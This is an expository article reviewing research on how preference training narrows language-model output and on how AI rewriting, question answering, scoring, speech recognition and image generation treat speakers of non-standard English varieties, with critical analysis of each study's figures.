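*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2026 conference paper, blames some of this sharpening on annotators. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Annotators who compare two equally good responses may therefore choose the more ordinary one. The paper calls this tendency typicality bias and writes the reward as

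r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is the response, and r_true is how well the response does the task. The reference model, such as the base model from pretraining, gives the response a probability π_ref(y | x), which stands in for how familiar the text is. The number α is the strength of the bias. The noise ε(x) is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels out.

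Preference training looks for a new model π that earns a high average reward minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring response every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best model is

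π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting the biased reward turns the α term into an extra power of π_ref:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally good responses keep their original proportions. Any positive α increases the share of the most common response. Suppose two populations' answers are equally good and the reference model splits 80/20 between them. If α equals β, γ is 2, and the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94/6. The last column below shows the same calculation for the three phrases in the memo.

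| γ | Majority's answer | Minority's answer | Memos with "severally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| 1.5 | 89% | 11% | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1 in 370,000 |

To keep its 20% share, the minority's answer would have to be better than the majority's by α · log 4. Sharpening still benefits users on average. If users also split 80/20, the proportion who get their own population's answer rises from 68% at γ = 1 to 76% at γ = 2, but among minority users it falls from 20% to 6%.

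The formula treats familiarity as one quantity, although familiarity depends on the reader. "Severally" is improbable under a model trained mostly on American text, but an annotator in Lagos may find it ordinary. If the annotators come from the same populations as most of the training text, a small population loses influence in pretraining and again in preference training. Annotators from Lagos might have a typicality bias that favors Nigerian usage instead.

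### How strong is the bias?

To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's probability under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and checked whether people had rated the more probable response in each pair as more helpful.

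People tended to prefer the more probable response. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that was more probable by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being preferred. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though, and a clumsy or disorganised one is likely to be both less probable and less helpful. Some of the regression's estimate of typicality bias may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. This problem is worse in a supplementary test, which didn't match the responses even for correctness. In that test, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets,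 but GPT-4 had supplied the judgments in one of the datasets.

The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. If a response has T tokens, a reward based on the average gives γ = 1 + α/(βT). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the original formula gives γ = 6.7, which would eliminate almost any minority answer. For a 200-token response, the corrected formula gives 1.03, which would have little effect. The bias could still be strong for very short answers, but the HelpSteer estimates don't show how much it sharpens a real chatbot's outputs.

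### Where the variety goes

Annotators can't be the only cause of this narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained by trial and error often settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions, which can happen without any bias in the rewards. This effect is also separate from the Borda count, which determines how responses rank when annotators disagree.

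Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through three versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. The researchers generated 16 answers to every request in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

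| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference training. Its 2.3 million example answers came from only two other models, which may have passed on their own narrowness. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model but trained on examples from more sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity before the preference stage removed much of it again. Some of the preference judgments came from GPT models, so even this drop isn't a clean test of human typicality bias. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its diversity.

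Some of the diversity lost in post-training is no loss in quality, because a base model makes more mistakes and its mistakes vary. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test. On PRISM, which includes questions about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Questions about contested topics have no answer key, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of that loss was fewer errors and how much was fewer points of view.

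The main measure compares meanings, so it captures little about dialect. A model could express 16 different opinions, all in Standard American English. During post-training, the variety of meaning fell while the variety of wording held steady or increased.

### Models that can describe a split but not reproduce it

A model that always gives the majority's answer may still be able to report the minority's. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. But when they asked it to state the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

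That description was easy because the request contained the numbers. A test with 100 American opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to know how people answer. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, each with a specified age, race, sex, education, income and party. The total variation distance between these answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they instead asked once for the whole population's distribution, the distance was 0.22, which is still a sizeable error. In a smaller test, they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical.

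Post-training seems to make this worse. On five artificial distributions, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 for a base Llama model to 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as imitation of example answers, with no preference training, which again suggests that annotators' choices don't fully explain the effect. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further pretraining on code did not increase the distance, which was 0.17 for a Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens of code.

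These comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is now old. Jang and colleagues also found that five other model families strongly favoured certain numbers when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, but they had no matching base models for the largest models.

A chatbot that removes "severally" from every memo may therefore still retain information about how often Nigerians use the word, and prompts that ask for several answers at once can recover some of it.

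### Fine-tuning can also leave too much variety

Narrowing is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match, and expresses the result as a ratio. If people split 80/20 between two answers, two random people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a model splits 94/6, two of its answers match about 89% of the time, so the ratio is 0.89 / 0.68, or about 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means that they are more varied.

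Four small instruction-tuned models were trained further on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth began near 1, but a little training made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

Before training on human solutions to programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The training moved all four towards the human level. The Qwen models' extra variety may partly be errors, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

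Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that has learned a population's answers well enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always narrows a model, but it offers no such assurance about preference training, which aims for high reward rather than a faithful copy of anyone's answers. Matching probability also can't show whose answers a model gives. A model that swapped the majority and the minority, answering 20/80 where people split 80/20, would still have a perfect ratio of 1.

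### Values in everyday answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people to find out whether chatbots cover the range of answers people want. For the project, called Community Alignment, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to improve at public speaking, and chose the best of four responses.

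Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional answer might offer comfort through faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time. Each of these sets had one answer from each end of the dimension, a balanced answer, and a default answer from a Llama model.

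People's preferences centred on the balanced answers but varied widely within every country. They differed little between countries, so a separate chatbot for each country would not have solved the problem.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced response. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' most typical answers therefore differed from people's most typical preferences. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

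The models' English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored, on both dimensions, at least as high as the lowest score any model reached on that dimension. It is not the share of people who liked the responses.

Chance probably makes people look more varied than they are. About 70% of the sets concerned these two dimensions, so each person's score on one of them is based on roughly seven choices, while a model's score averages over all the relevant requests. With only seven choices each, even people with identical tastes would get somewhat different scores. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the requests would show how much of the spread reflects real differences between people.

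Another result from the study avoids this problem because it involves only the models. The researchers drew four responses from a model to each request, which is usually the most that annotators see. When they looked for traditional values or for survival values, none of the four responses expressed them in 60 to 80% of cases. (Their averages over the models imply slightly higher figures, 85% for traditional values and 70% for survival values.) GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on 80 to 91% of test responses, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

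Sampling at a higher temperature did not reliably counter this narrowing. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of the next token, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the range of values expressed did not consistently widen. Different words can still express the same values. The probabilities can also be too lopsided for the available settings to even out. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the top answer was over a million times as likely as the next, and a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

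The study compared finished models with each other, not with their base versions, so it can't show how much of the lean came from post-training. But it does show how the lean can persist. Annotators can't choose a traditional answer if they never see one, so the preference data contains no sign that anybody wants it. The researchers therefore recommend deliberately varying the candidate answers.

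### When models learn from selected output

Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, as Olmo 3's did, and they usually keep only the output they judge to be good. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated what repeated selection does to a minority. Their model was only a statistical description of a set of points, most of them in one cluster and the rest in a smaller one. In each round, they fitted the model to the current points and generated new ones, which either replaced the old points or were added to them. In some versions, they kept only the new points closest to a fixed target. The table shows the smaller cluster's share after 200 rounds.

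| Points per round | Replace | Replace and select | Accumulate | Accumulate and select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 16% |
| 300 | 11% | 0% | 21% | 17% |
| 500 | 21% | 1.2% | 24% | 16% |

With 100 points, replacing the data removed the minority even without selection. A small group's share drifts by chance, and once a round contains none of its points, later models have no examples of the group to learn from. Larger samples mostly prevented this, but not when selection was also used. Keeping the old data reduced the loss.

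Qiao and colleagues found something similar with an image generator. When they selected its output by similarity to photographs of aeroplanes, it quickly began producing fewer images of the other nine kinds of object in its training set.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. However, Qiao and colleagues prove that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, selecting towards a fixed target eventually removes all variety even if developers keep the old data, though the loss slows over time.

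The sharpening formula gives a rough idea of how this could affect text. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, and post-training sharpens each model with γ = 2, a minority answer that starts at 20% falls to 5.9% in the first model and 0.4% in the second. If half of each later training set is instead new human text with the original 80/20 split, the minority answer doesn't disappear but settles at about 1.4% of what the models write.

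## What speakers of other varieties get: rewriting, scoring and speech recognition

The manager in Lagos got back an accurate memo and could have restored "severally", but other users lose more. A student who asks a question in Singaporean English may get a wrong answer when the same question in standard English would have got a right one. A job applicant with a Nigerian accent may score lower than an American who said the same words, and will probably never find out.

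These harms need different remedies. Erasing a writer's style is a loss only if the writer wanted to keep it, so an instruction or a setting may prevent it. Developers can only prevent wrong answers and garbled transcripts by making the model understand the variety better. Lower scores for the same content are the hardest to correct, because the people they harm usually don't operate the system and can't compare their scores with anyone else's.

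### When a model rewrites a text

Navneet and colleagues collected 951 emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, and 539 American ones as a baseline. They listed 108 markers of the three varieties, such as "do the needful", "lah" and "discuss about". Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote every text under three instructions, which produced 22,350 outputs. Software then counted the markers that remained.

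Models erased 10.26% of markers on average, but this headline figure probably understates the loss. It is an average per text, and it seems to include texts that had no listed marker. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers. The researchers also counted the markers lost under one of the instructions, which was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct. The five models removed 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers, or 53%. They removed 72% of the markers of politeness and social position, such as "respected sir", 56% of the grammatical markers and 37% of the vocabulary.

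A user who types that instruction has asked for a change, but has named a register and not a country. In an email to a superior in Delhi, "kindly" is already professional, and it carries a respect for rank that "please" doesn't. The other two instructions make it easier to tell what the user wanted:

| Instruction | Average erasure per text |
|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatically correct | 11.6% |
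| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.3% |
| Improve clarity and grammar, but preserve cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.2% |

Dropping the word "professional" reduced erasure by only a fifth, so most of it happened without any request for a more formal tone. Changing "discuss about" to "discuss" arguably improves the grammar, but changing "kindly" to "please" does not. The third instruction explicitly asked the model to keep these expressions, yet about 71% of the original erasure still occurred, which is a failure to follow instructions whatever one thinks about language standards. If the same proportion holds for individual markers, the models removed nearly 38% of the expressions they were told to keep.

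Navneet and colleagues conclude that preserving style doesn't sacrifice meaning, because the third instruction also gave slightly higher similarity scores between the original and the rewrite. But across the five models they compared, those that erased more markers stayed closer to the original meaning. Mistral erased the most (20.5% per text under the first instruction) and had the highest similarity, 0.86, while Qwen3 erased the least (3.5%) and had the lowest, 0.59. Perhaps some models added comments or quoted the original, which would preserve the markers and lower the similarity. Either way, a low erasure rate doesn't by itself make a model a better editor.

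The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show how many of the changes Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian writers would have welcomed. It also had no list of American markers, such as "touch base" and "reach out", for comparison. If the models replace those as readily as "revert back", part of the effect is a general tendency to replace stock phrases.

A smaller study, Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version. GPT-4 removed the Nigerian features when rewriting and rated the Nigerian versions as less professional on a scale from 1 to 10, describing local usages as "informalities" or "errors". Four pairs is a very small sample. Even if the Nigerian version scored lower in all four, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen. But the reasons GPT-4 gave are informative,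 because educated Nigerians use this variety in journalism, and a newsroom that asks for a professionalism check presumably wants to know what suits its own audience.

Some tools change people's writing before they have asked for any editing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write about their own cultural practices and values either with inline suggestions from a model or without AI. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western writing styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

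The Indian writers were free to ignore the suggestions, but accepting a change is weaker consent than requesting it. A person who accepts a convenient phrase is choosing between that phrase and more typing, and may not notice their style drifting over a whole essay. The lower productivity gain is a separate harm, which writers can't avoid by rejecting suggestions because rejecting them is what takes the time.

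People who do want standard English may also gain less from it than they hope. A researcher warns in Stanford HAI's *How language bias persists in scientific publishing despite AI tools* that new ways of ranking people may emerge even when they have tools to write more like a dominant group.

### Replies to ten kinds of English

In an earlier study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 roughly 50 informal messages by native speakers in each of ten varieties of English. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. For Standard American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages, and for Standard British English they had 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan, and between 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Jamaican, Singaporean and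 African American English.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. The features of the two standard varieties include some, such as the *-s* in "that helps", that almost any reply in standard English will contain. Eight of the nine British features that survived are also correct in American English. A reply is also the chatbot's own text, and a person from Chicago who answers a letter from Kingston doesn't normally switch to Jamaican English. Whether a model should is a separate dispute.

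Spelling is better evidence, because a model can use British spelling without imitating anybody. Of the messages in Standard British English, 45% had recognisably British spellings and 4% had American ones. Of the replies to them, 5% had British spellings and 33% had American ones. For Nigerian English, British spellings fell from 22% of messages to 1% of replies, while American spellings rose from 2% to 45%.

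Fleisig and colleagues then asked native speakers of each variety to rate replies to messages in that variety on five-point scales. On average, speakers of the eight other varieties rated the replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties did. They also rated the model's understanding of the messages 9% lower. But they rated the replies as 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other ratings. The researchers suggest that raters may associate standard English with respect.

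The messages came from different sources, including personal letters, Reddit posts and text messages, so the chatbot's task differed somewhat between groups. Each group also had its own raters. If Jamaican raters are generally harsher than American ones, the gap will look too large. The study could have checked for this by having all the raters score a few of the same replies.

Telling the model to match the writer's style did not help. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 seemed to understand less and its replies became more stereotyping. GPT-4 imitated better and seemed to understand more, but its imitations of the eight varieties came across as 14% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply slightly cringeworthy, while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". Both models are old, and later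 ones may well imitate better. The result still shows that keeping a user's style is different from imitating it, and only a setting that keeps it is an obvious remedy for an unwanted edit.

### Wrong answers to the same question

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite three standard tests in six dialects, changing the questions but not the answers. They reported that Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini were up to 20% less accurate on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

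That figure counts only questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions can't rise, so every changed answer counts as a loss, even if the model was guessing. The table shows both ways of counting for Singaporean English, which had the largest losses overall. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google.

| Test | Model | Accuracy in standard English | Accuracy in Singaporean English | Right answers that became wrong |
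|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 66.5% | 16.7% |
| BoolQ | Mistral 7B | 85.4% | 79.8% | 11.8% |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 87.7% | 84.6% | 7.7% |
| MMLU | Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

Gemma 2B has the biggest loss in the last column, even though its accuracy didn't change. It does little better than chance on MMLU, where random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Rewording the questions changed about 7% of all its answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. GPT-4o-mini lost about 8% and gained about 5%, a net drop of roughly 3 points. Rewording the questions within standard English would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to dialect.

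The largest net drop in the study, 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU in Chicano English, is also misleading because part of it comes from comparing different questions. The standard score comes from 11,672 questions, but the software could alter only 6,772 for that dialect. On the altered questions, GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of its right answers and scored 65.4%. It therefore can't have scored more than 68.7% on the same questions before they were altered, so the dialect lowered its score by at most 3.3 points.

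For African American English, the net changes ran from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 3.6, broadly in line with the average loss of about 3 points in *The Dialect Tax*. A 3-point loss is much less alarming than 20%, but it still means about one extra wrong answer in every 33 questions, caused only by the wording. The loss may be larger for real speakers, since Pan and colleagues cite research in which accuracy fell further on text written by dialect speakers than on text produced by the same kind of software.

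They also identified three grammatical rules responsible for much of the loss: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a reason"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun ("she a doctor"), and using "y'all". Where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect, and for 64 to 85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English.

The rules differed in their effects: dropping "the" rarely hurt, while moving a phrase to the front of the sentence hurt every model. If particular constructions confuse models, developers can work on those constructions. But the percentages don't show that three rules cause most of the harm to dialect speakers, because they cover only questions that each rule could change. They also rest on the one-sided way of counting, which treats almost any change to a shaky answer as damage.

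Dialect can affect the quality of an answer as well as its accuracy. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models' explanations in response to African American English prompts also differed in sophistication and readability. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an audit of a commercial product, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which gave lower-quality responses to prompts in minority dialects. Typos made the difference worse, which matters because shoppers rarely proofread their questions.

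### Lower scores for the same words

A model can recognize every word a speaker says and still give them a lower score. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, although everyone read the same script.

When everyone reads the same script, differences in score can't come from the content of their answers, though they may come from pace, fluency or microphones. Whether a score should reflect how someone speaks depends on its purpose. A test of spoken English may legitimately include how easy someone is to understand, although listeners in Lagos and London would disagree about who is easy to understand, but a job interview is supposed to assess what the applicant said.

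The right remedy depends on whether the models misrecognized the speakers' words or recognized them correctly and still gave lower scores. An employer could test this by giving the same model an accurate transcript. If the gap disappears, it comes from the audio, and scoring checked transcripts would protect applicants until the problem is fixed. Better speech recognition won't help if the model transcribes the recording perfectly and still scores it lower.

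Other tests of models that listen to speech have had mixed results. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on spoken English questions stayed between 78.75% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 5.25 points. This suggests the model understood these accents about equally well, but multiple-choice accuracy can't show whether it rates some speakers lower than others.

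Open-ended tasks give a model more room to treat people differently. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' outputs shift with a real speaker's accent. On one collection of 24 speakers, the average shift was about four times as large when the models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates (8.25 against 1.97 on the study's scale). Hiring, the setting that worries people most, had the smallest effect. That is in some tension with the Washington result, but a shift in outputs and a gap in scores are different measures. Even a small bias also matters when many people compete for one job.

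*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice three models gave in response to the same words spoken in six accents. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to a Southern British accent and its least helpful to an Eastern European one, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models, the gap was 0.14. The answers were almost uniformly polite. But when a language model picked the best and worst answers from mixed groups instead of rating them one at a time, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The effect may be real in LFM2-Audio but too small to show up when the models are pooled.

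Written dialect can also affect scores. In *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, November 2026), Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji describe testing ten open models on housing decisions. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate, and the researchers measured how strongly the models relied on words such as "reliable" or "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

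If a model prefers Standard American English to African American English, it may be reacting to the writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige. The choice of Standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin helps separate these explanations. Both suggest a Nigerian writer but differ greatly in prestige, so a gap between them is harder to attribute to race.

The study produced more than half a million scores, but the number of independent cases is closer to 260. The scores came from 31,200 combinations of sentence, model and situation, so each combination must have produced about 16, presumably for different adjectives. Orji's claim that any difference must come from the dialect alone is a little too strong, because people use Pidgin mostly in informal settings, and a model might judge an informal message to a landlord harshly in any dialect. Adding a casual version in Standard American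 English would separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the people who wrote matched pairs of tweets in Standard American English and African American English. The models showed more bias when they saw both tweets together than when they rated each one alone. An employer or landlord who asks a model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get a more biased result than one who has it score them separately.

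These judgments of people are partly hostile stereotypes, but a score for a text can have a similar effect. When GPT-4 rated a Nigerian news text as less professional, an editor might well have read that as a judgment of the journalist.

### Speech recognition

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is word error rate. Researchers compare the system's transcript with a human one and count the words it substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), then divide by the number of words in the human transcript (*N*):

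word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker of African American English says "She happy about the test", pronouncing the last word "tes'", and the system writes "She is happy about the text". It has inserted one word and substituted another, which makes two errors in five spoken words, an error rate of 40%. The formula counts both errors the same, although "text" is the worse one because it changes the meaning, while "is" changes only the dialect.

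The result also depends on the human transcript used as the answer key. If the transcriber had changed the sentence to standard English and written "She is happy about the test", the system would have made one error in six words, or 17%. It would appear much more accurate because the transcript, like the system's output, followed standard English.

In the best-known measurement, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognition systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances. The error rate for speakers of African American English was roughly double that for other speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the gap was just as large on identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it mainly to how the systems processed sound, and less to how they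 predicted which words follow which.

Systems have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking in a 2026 evaluation by Metzger and colleagues, which Mojarad and Tang cite. The evaluation covered 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets.

For their own study, Mojarad and Tang tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They examined two features from the example above, the missing "is" or "are" and the reduced consonant at the end of a word, as in "tes'". The missing verb had the larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance, while the reduced consonant mainly affected the word it was in. When both occurred, their effects added up without amplifying each other, although the researchers can't rule out a moderate interaction.

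When white and Black speakers come from separate recording projects, differences in equipment or background noise can look like differences in dialect. Comparing speakers within one collection reduces this risk. The interviews here range from 1966 to 2019, so the older recordings may raise the overall error rate, but this is less of a problem when comparing features.

Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Dialect speakers can therefore see fewer errors while falling further behind relative to other speakers. If one group's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and another's from 20% to 15%, both improve by 5 percentage points, but the second group's rate goes from two to three times the first's.

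The problem extends well beyond African American English. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, found large differences in error rates across 26 accent groups for two widely used systems, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Seamless-M4T. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which Whisper did better on North American accents than on British and Australian ones, even though those accents are also prestigious. *AfriVox*, a benchmark that covers more than 100 African English accents, raises concerns about unscripted speech in particular. Tests that use prepared sentences read aloud may therefore overstate how well the systems work, since people rarely follow a script when they dictate a message or talk to a doctor.

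Transcription errors can also lower people's scores. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe job interviews automatically and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment. Schools use speech recognition for oral reading tests. An applicant loses points when the software misses a keyword, even if the scoring model has no bias, and a child who pronounces "test" as "tes'" could lose a mark despite reading the word correctly.

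Human readers make a similar mistake. For *Lost in Transcription* (2026), researchers took four TED talks by young men of South Asian appearance and replaced the audio with AI-generated voices in two accents, one of them American. Errors in the subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the talk and the speaker, although the speaker did not make the subtitles.

Many people try to avoid these errors by changing how they talk. In a 2021 study that Mojarad and Tang cite, African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel the technology was not made for them, and that they altered their speech so that it would be recognized. If the altered speech is transcribed perfectly, a company that calculates its error rate from its own logs would count the result as a success.

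## What image generators draw when the person is unspecified

A written reply can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but a photorealistic picture has to show all three. If the user leaves them out, the image generator has to supply a default. That default depends on the training pictures and on several choices developers make later.

### One blurred photograph, many faces

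The same problem arises when software sharpens a photograph. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presented a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. In one example, the output is 32 times as wide and as high as the input, so each blurred pixel becomes 1,024 sharp ones. Many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so it can't show which face was photographed.

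Earlier upscaling programs usually minimised squared error, so their best output was the average of all the sharp faces that fit the input, weighted by how likely each one is in the training data. This average looks smeared and matches no real face. PULSE instead searches a face generator called StyleGAN for one realistic face that matches the input when shrunk. The search scores faces only on that match, so a white stranger's face can score as well as the right one.

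When someone gave PULSE a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it returned an image of a white man. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, ran the program on blurred pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu, and it returned images of white women.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". VentureBeat's *AI Weekly A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* mentions some evidence for this, a partial analysis of StyleGAN's training photographs that found far more white men and women than Black women. PULSE's developers also blamed the data. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a version they trained on more diverse faces got people's race right 79 to 90% of the time.

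Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that blaming data alone plays down systemic bias in the field. The artist Mario Klingemann objected on more technical grounds, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. He searched StyleGAN, the generator PULSE uses, from different random starting points and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. StyleGAN could therefore already draw such faces, but PULSE's search had missed them.

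These explanations are compatible. Unbalanced data probably made white faces easier to find, and the search returned only one face even when many others fit. Better data would make the mistake rarer, but the result would still be a guess. People also chose the dataset, the search method and the tests, so fixing the data doesn't answer Gebru's wider objection.

### How captions create a default

Text-to-image generators learn from captioned pictures, and people often leave out of captions what they take for granted. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) suggests that captions for pictures of white people may omit race for this reason.

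Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of doctors, 70 of men and 30 of women. Five of the men's captions say "male doctor", and 20 of the women's say "female doctor". The remaining captions just say "doctor", and their pictures show 65 men and 10 women. A generator that matches these proportions exactly will draw a man for "a doctor" 87% of the time, although only 70% of the doctors in its data are men.

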